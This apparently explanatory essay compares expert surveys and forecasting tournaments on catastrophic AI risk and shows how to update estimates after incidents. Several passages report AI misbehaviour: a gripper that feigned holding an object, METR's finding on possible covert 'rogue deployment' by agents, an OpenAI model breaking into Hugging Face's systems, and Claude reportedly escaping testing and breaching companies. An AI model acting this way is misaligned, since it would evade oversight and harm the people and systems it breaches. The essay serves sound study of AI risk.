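Which danger the researchers ranked highest depends on how a reader groups the scenarios. They rated superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse about equally likely individually. But three of the scenarios, including superintelligence, involve powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median researcher gave those three a combined 50%. A report could accurately conclude either that misaligned AI was the leading worry or that no scenario stood out.

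The survey also found that 69% of the researchers had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since they started working in the field. They may have found its premises less convincing, or they may have learned of other scenarios, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years, and thought one of those might happen first. The researchers answered in 2020, before ChatGPT, before *AI 2027* and before the term "gradual disempowerment" was in use, so the survey can't show what that community believes now.

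### Researchers who build AI

The Delphi panel and the 2020 group both consisted of people who study AI's dangers. The research group AI Impacts has instead surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, most of whom work on making AI more capable. In its 2023 survey, more than half of the 2,778 respondents thought that at least six AI scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality.

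AI Impacts also asked about extinction, using different wordings for different groups. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI.

The second event is one way the first could happen, so the researchers as a group broke the conjunction rule, as the professional analysts did over Poland. A few extra words doubled the median, a larger change than most of the differences between risks in the Delphi study.

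In a University College London-led survey of AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, although news reports can easily present it as a refutation. Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood the internet with lies. They might all name lies as their main worry. A survey would then find that 0% were mainly worried about extinction, but that wouldn't mean they considered it impossible or unlikely enough to ignore.

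A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction when asked for a number may never have thought about the risk before and may not want anyone to spend money on reducing it. The AI Impacts question can't be used to tell her apart from a researcher who gives the same number but thinks about the risk most of the time.

### Why the answers differ

| | Delphi study | 2020 survey | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL-led survey |
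|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Experts on AI risk | Safety and governance researchers | Machine-learning authors | AI researchers |
| Question | How likely is each level of harm? | Which route, if AI causes a catastrophe? | How likely is extinction or similar? | What is your main worry? |
| Threshold | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or an equivalent | Existential catastrophe | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None |
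| Result | Five risks almost level | Five scenarios almost level | Median of 5% or 10% | 3% chose existential risk |

The threshold for catastrophe probably explains much of the gap between the estimates. The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. These estimates would be compatible if most of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind were far smaller.

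Some of the catastrophes experts had in mind may have been much smaller than others. One panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently spreading the scale's $100 billion threshold over five years. On this reading, millions of ordinary frauds can add up to a catastrophe. Another expert might have read the same line of the scale and pictured a single event that wrecked the world economy. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion because early testers pointed out that some risks were already doing that much damage, but the higher figure didn't remove the ambiguity.

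An average can hide this kind of misunderstanding. Suppose nine experts imagine a single disaster and give it a 1% chance, while a tenth adds up years of fraud and gives 91%. The mean is 10%, which matches none of their answers, and the median is 1%. The Delphi study reports means, while the best-known results of the 2020 and AI Impacts surveys are medians, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The Delphi data are public, so someone could check how much a few high answers raised each mean.

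The financial threshold also affects the order. Experts can judge a harm such as cybercrime "catastrophic" by adding up losses that people already measure in dollars. To judge a loss of political influence catastrophic, they have to match it to a description such as "authoritarian lock-in", which they may reserve for the end of democracy everywhere. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture the thresholds for security threats than for gradual social change. That would move causally close pathways up the ranking even if no expert was biased against slow ones.

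Each Delphi panellist rated only the risks in his or her own field, so the severity ranking compares the opinions of partly different groups. For example, the 34 people who knew about environmental harm helped to put it among the five risks still above 10% with safeguards. If people tend to specialise in what frightens them, every score may be too high. The ranking would stay the same if specialists in every field exaggerated equally, but a small field might attract only the most worried people. Researchers could test this by having some experts rate a few risks outside their field and comparing the results.

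The surveys also use different categories. The 2020 survey's scenarios were meant to be mutually exclusive, whereas the Delphi list includes both causes and the harms they lead to. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe products, both of which someone else could have counted under another heading. "Competitive dynamics" could not have come top in 2020 because it wasn't an option, so a researcher worried about racing would have had to put her probability on whatever she expected the race to cause.

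### Objections and the organisers' replies

Critics have challenged what these surveys count as harm. One Delphi panellist called the severity question "severely flawed" because it ignored benefits. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if the same technology made the country richer overall. Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. If a biased medical tool causes some deaths, should an expert count all of them, or only those that doctors would have prevented without the tool?

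Saeri and colleagues accept that their scale is imprecise but say this is unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 kinds of risk. They tested it on six people beforehand and suggest a separate study to agree on a better one. Some imprecision is fair to expect from a single scale, but they could have told experts whether to subtract benefits without making it longer. This omission weakens the results for unemployment much more than those for weapons, since a pathogen that kills a million people has no comparable benefits.

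A second criticism is that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the Delphi survey. The team invited 826 experts, directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 completed it. The team concedes this possible bias, and also that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. It chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. This is a good reason to take the specialists' comparisons between risks seriously, but it doesn't support the absolute probabilities they gave.

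The organisers don't always keep to that distinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, begins with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and adds that most established risk management frameworks would call such a chance intolerable. The full study makes a similar comparison, citing American dam safety guidelines among others. But in a footnote it describes its percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Engineers use records of other dams to estimate the chance that a dam will fail. The experts' figures may justify more work on AI risk, but they can't show that AI has exceeded a limit designed for estimates based on such records.

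The 2020 survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. That includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe and very capable AI system would have prevented if someone had built it. A critic objected that this definition combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, although the first is a reason to slow AI development and the second is a reason to speed it up.

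The organisers replied that they had meant to include both, because better decisions about AI could prevent either, but admitted that they should have said so. They guessed that few respondents had thought of the second kind. They added that the survey was meant to identify what might go wrong, not what to do about it. The critic was right that the results can't guide policy on their own. If half of the 20% for "other" came from people who feared that AI would arrive too late, the survey would be evidence for two opposite policies, and readers couldn't tell this from the published figures.

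## How research communities come to hold their priorities

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many people into AI safety, including Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2020 Garfinkel doubted much of the argument that had first convinced him, and 69% of the researchers surveyed that year had lowered their estimates for the superintelligence scenario. They kept working on AI risk, often for other reasons. They may have learned something or found new arguments for a conclusion they didn't want to give up.

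### From one superintelligence to several dangers

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) identifies three features of Bostrom's argument: the danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend; one system's abilities jump instead of improving gradually; and the likely result is an existential catastrophe. The jump matters because without it, rival systems could hold that system back, developers could learn from their mistakes, and a system with bad goals would probably reveal them before it was strong enough to win.

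Later arguments dropped some of these features.

| Argument | Do AI systems have the wrong goals? | Must one system jump ahead? | Is the result existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | Yes | No | Left open |
| Misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value | Not necessarily | No | Rarely, in Adamczewski's view |

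Bostrom's version requires one AI system to be far ahead of all the others, while Christiano and Grace's only requires AI systems as a group to be far ahead of people, whose values then gradually stop mattering. Adamczewski noted that people had generally worked out the later arguments in less detail. A reader added that misuse, war and competition could be dangers of any important technology. Gradual disempowerment resembles the argument about competition, although Kulveit and colleagues do think it could be existential.

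Garfinkel explained his doubts in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). If AI improves gradually, he argued, people should see clumsy or minor attempts at deception long before any system could destroy the world. They had already seen a robotic gripper that learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. Children also lie, and get caught, before they become good at it. But people may not fix the problems they notice. The reader who commented on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that a slightly misaligned system might be hard to correct and still useful enough that people kept using it.

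Garfinkel compared Bostrom's argument to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The conclusion might still be true, and someone might repair the argument, but nobody should treat the matter as settled. Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential accident had dropped roughly tenfold. He had become more worried about other dangers from AI, but not enough to offset this drop.

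Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments more plausible but worried that many of them had been made only in a couple of blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, had criticised Christiano's account of how AI could fail. Economists have long studied what happens when people hire someone whose interests differ from their own, and Hanson said nothing in that research suggests that a cleverer doctor or mechanic is a worse one to hire. Christiano replied, but the exchange soon ended. Garfinkel thought an argument needed much more scrutiny than that before it could justify millions of dollars in spending and many career changes. He still considered AI one of the best areas to work in, because it was neglected and he saw no certain way to improve the long-term future. Carlsmith, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues have since set out newer arguments at length, which partly addresses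 his concern.

### When a new argument is a bad sign

At a 2019 conference, Richard Ngo noticed that people gave at least six different reasons for working on AI safety. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) treats this variety as weak evidence against the quality of the arguments. If a field's conclusion stays the same while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to support a conclusion they already hold.

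An early advocate of AI safety objected that many of the supposedly new arguments had come up in the first discussions, but that nobody had written them up clearly. Ngo then suggested three explanations for the change in arguments. Newcomers may have joined because of the old arguments, rejected them and developed their own. The original advocates may have changed their minds. Or the advocates may have believed the newer arguments all along and said less about them. Ngo thought only the third explanation, a change of emphasis, would leave the case for AI safety as strong as before.

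Ideas about who belongs to the field may also have changed. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that some people in 2010 must already have thought the main danger was bad people using AI. If they were only later counted as part of the field, its arguments would have changed without anyone changing their mind.

Having many different arguments for a concern doesn't by itself show that the concern is mistaken. Ngo, crediting the researcher Beth Barnes, imagined people in the 1930s who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. They might have had several reasons, some of which would look silly now, and still have been right to worry.

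One way to tell learning from rationalisation is to check whether people's confidence changes when their arguments do. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and 15 of those percentage points come from a sudden takeover. If she stops believing in sudden jumps and cuts the 15 points to 3, her total should fall to 8%. It can rise again if she later finds a good argument for gradual disempowerment. But if she always finds a new argument that keeps the total at 20%, she is probably choosing arguments to fit the number. Garfinkel passes this test because he let his estimate fall. The 69% of researchers who lowered their estimates for the superintelligence scenario may pass too, but the published results didn't cover other scenarios, so their overall estimates might not have changed.

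A new argument should usually change people's work as well. Someone who expects a sudden takeover needs to solve alignment before the first very capable system exists, while someone who expects a slow loss of influence has more reason to study labour markets and voting. Adamczewski urged researchers to say which argument actually motivates them, partly because the best strategy depends on it. Donors should ask for an explanation if an organisation swaps one argument for another and its budget stays the same.

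### Whether sceptics just haven't read the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to test how far familiarity with AI safety explains their views. About 10% of the people he emailed replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that other people overstate the risk of catastrophe. A second group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

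People with the tool outlook generally knew less about AI safety. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Of all participants, 21% said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, so many accepted an important part of the idea without knowing the term well.

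Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas may explain some scepticism about the risks better than real disagreement does, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship, where they would have picked up both the terminology and the concern about risk.

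In a better test within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. One was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. If sceptics simply hadn't met the arguments, reading one should have changed some minds, but none of the readings had a clear effect. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

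Kestin and Soares studied the audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk. Before the talk, they found no significant link between how much people knew about the arguments and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Nearly everyone there had chosen to hear about AI risk, which may be why familiarity made so little difference.

Field's two outlooks also leave out people who see AI as a tool but still expect it to cause a catastrophe. One participant said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI rather than from harms that accumulate slowly. Someone with that view could agree that people can always turn AI off but still be very worried that they won't.

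### Two groups who understood each other and still disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave participants a stronger reason to change their minds. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term predictions) and 89 experts worked through four stages over several months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

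Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this with a smaller project in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to find out why they disagreed.

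| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
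| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The discussion barely moved the sceptics. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain why the discussion had so little effect. However, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

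Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would displace people. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar probabilities of severe harm in the next thousand years, but the sceptics thought displacement would take centuries longer. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

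The results have little bearing on gradual disempowerment. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. That definition excludes a future in which humanity is rich and healthy but has lost all its influence.

### Why no single event would settle it

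Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if nobody found this after years of progress. A positive finding would worry the sceptics more, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations.

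For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned person, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. One event can't do much more. Suppose an event occurs that both groups agree is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptics should then raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.36%, and the concerned group from 20% to 43%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To bring a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the event would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming.

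Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Updating on peers' views can be sensible, because if people whose judgment she trusts become more worried, a forecaster can infer that they have probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this explanation more likely than simple conformity, but they couldn't rule conformity out. Even sensible deference can mislead a community. If one person changes her estimate because of a new experiment, and nine colleagues then change theirs because she did, an outsider may mistake their ten opinions for ten independent pieces of evidence.

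The concerned group also relied more than the sceptics on theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the project found this unsurprising, because predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than pointing to the historical record. Another replied that this probably explained the difference but didn't make the argument any more convincing. This commenter said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group should take it as a strong warning that theirs had failed to persuade intelligent people with good track records. The same commenter added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe the argument, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history.

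### What has happened since

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

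This counts somewhat against the sceptics' assumption that change is slow. But across all 38 questions, predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The best short-term forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues had also found that progress in many AI abilities wasn't a strong crux, so a sceptic can accept that she was wrong about the Olympiad without changing her mind about extinction.

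The question about METR is closer to an answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. This is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, but "plausibly" and "minimal" leave room for dispute, and it doesn't formally settle the question. Only new estimates from the 22 participants would show whether they had responded as they predicted.

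### Who chooses the topics

A research community's priorities also depend on who pays for the work. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after what it called a "shallow investigation". *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes the investigation as informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. Others at Open Philanthropy thought neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs.

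Asking people who are already alarmed is a poor way to find out whether alarm is justified. But few sceptics had studied the question in depth, so it is hard to say whom else Karnofsky should have asked. Open Philanthropy describes its giving as "hits-based", meaning that it accepts many failures in return for a few great successes, so it didn't need to be confident that the danger was real. It also affected later evidence, because it funded the project by Rosenberg and colleagues and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. At least in that case, the funding didn't produce a convenient answer, since the sceptics stayed sceptical.

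*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the culture that grew up around such funding, in which online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions recruit people and reinforce the community's ideas. Research on present harms such as bias, usually called AI ethics, has developed largely as a separate field. If researchers in each field mainly read and cite one another, they may mistake agreement among colleagues for agreement among everyone who has studied AI. Slow pathways could be the most neglected as a result. Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse, for example, starts with harms studied in AI ethics and ends with an outcome studied in AI safety, so each field could leave it to the other.

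These studies help explain which topics researchers choose, but they don't show that those topics are wrong. A community with forums, funders and prizes would probably form around a real danger as well as an imaginary one, as one has around cancer.

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Critics of warnings about AI sometimes question the motives behind them instead of addressing the arguments. *Big bang, low bar* objects to an editorial in *Nature* that compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said the warnings benefit technology companies. Some of the warnings came from leading scientists such as Stuart Russell, and the essay argues that the journal couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss them so confidently. The same principle applies to arguments made by people who dislike AI. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May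 suggests that some academics and artists have personal reasons to dislike AI, but says that pointing this out doesn't refute their arguments.

The origins of a belief matter to someone who can't assess the arguments and has to rely on experts. Agreement among a hundred specialists who each examined the evidence independently is worth much more than agreement among a hundred who joined the field because the same book convinced them, since the people it didn't convince went into other work. A policymaker in this position could look for people who studied the arguments without having chosen to work on them, such as the superforecasters.

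### What one incident should change

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its work with models that could run code or use the internet, slowed its testing and put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. OpenAI also started rewriting its safety framework, introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and added training controls to discourage deception. These measures mostly address the danger the incident revealed, although OpenAI took some of them partly because of Astra's abilities.

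People who rank AI risks had to decide how far to change their estimates after the incident. It was evidence, but it was also dramatic and easy to remember, so the availability heuristic could lead them to change their estimates too much. Separating its weight as evidence from its vividness requires estimating how much more likely such an incident is if the feared catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

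Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a company will lose control of an AI system and that this will end in catastrophe. She also thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face is three times as likely if this hypothesis is true (60%) as if it is false (20%).

| | Futures | Futures with such an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 100 | 60 |
| Hypothesis false | 900 | 180 |
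| Total | 1,000 | 240 |

Once the incident has happened, only the 240 futures in the last column are still possible. The hypothesis is true in 60 of them, so her estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. A rise to 50% would be justified only if the incident were nine times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. If her estimate is 50% and she can't defend a ratio of nine, the news coverage has probably influenced her more than the evidence.

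An incident should change the estimates only for the scenarios it bears on. A model breaking into a company's computers is almost no evidence about whether voters will keep their influence once AI does most of the work. If such an incident is equally likely whether or not gradual disempowerment lies ahead, the likelihood ratio is one and a 10% estimate for disempowerment should stay at 10%. If takeover and disempowerment had been ranked level, takeover would now justifiably rank higher because its own estimate had risen. Lowering the estimate for disempowerment just because everyone was talking about something else would be a mistake.

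The ratio of three is invented, and people could reasonably disagree about the real one. Someone who accepts Garfinkel's argument expects small failures to come before large ones even in futures that turn out well, because the small failures give people a chance to correct the problem. She might put the ratio at 1.2, which would raise her estimate only from 10% to about 12%. The incident is also better evidence that capable models will ignore restrictions than that they secretly seek power, because the model went beyond its limits while pursuing a task.

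Infosecurity Magazine also reported that Anthropic's Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. If this were independent evidence with another likelihood ratio of three, the researcher's estimate would rise from 25% to 50%. But companies train and test their models in similar ways, so after one such failure a second is less surprising whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and her estimate should rise by less. Ten more articles about the same break-in would add almost no evidence, although they would make it much easier to remember.

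The researcher can guard against hindsight by writing down her ratios before anything happens, much as the participants in the 2023 project estimated in advance how each crux would change their minds. She should also allow for the response to an incident. The break-in is a reason to think models are harder to control than she had believed, but the new safeguards may make them easier to control than they were in July. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 because people had started to pay attention, and she might reasonably do the same if the safeguards work.
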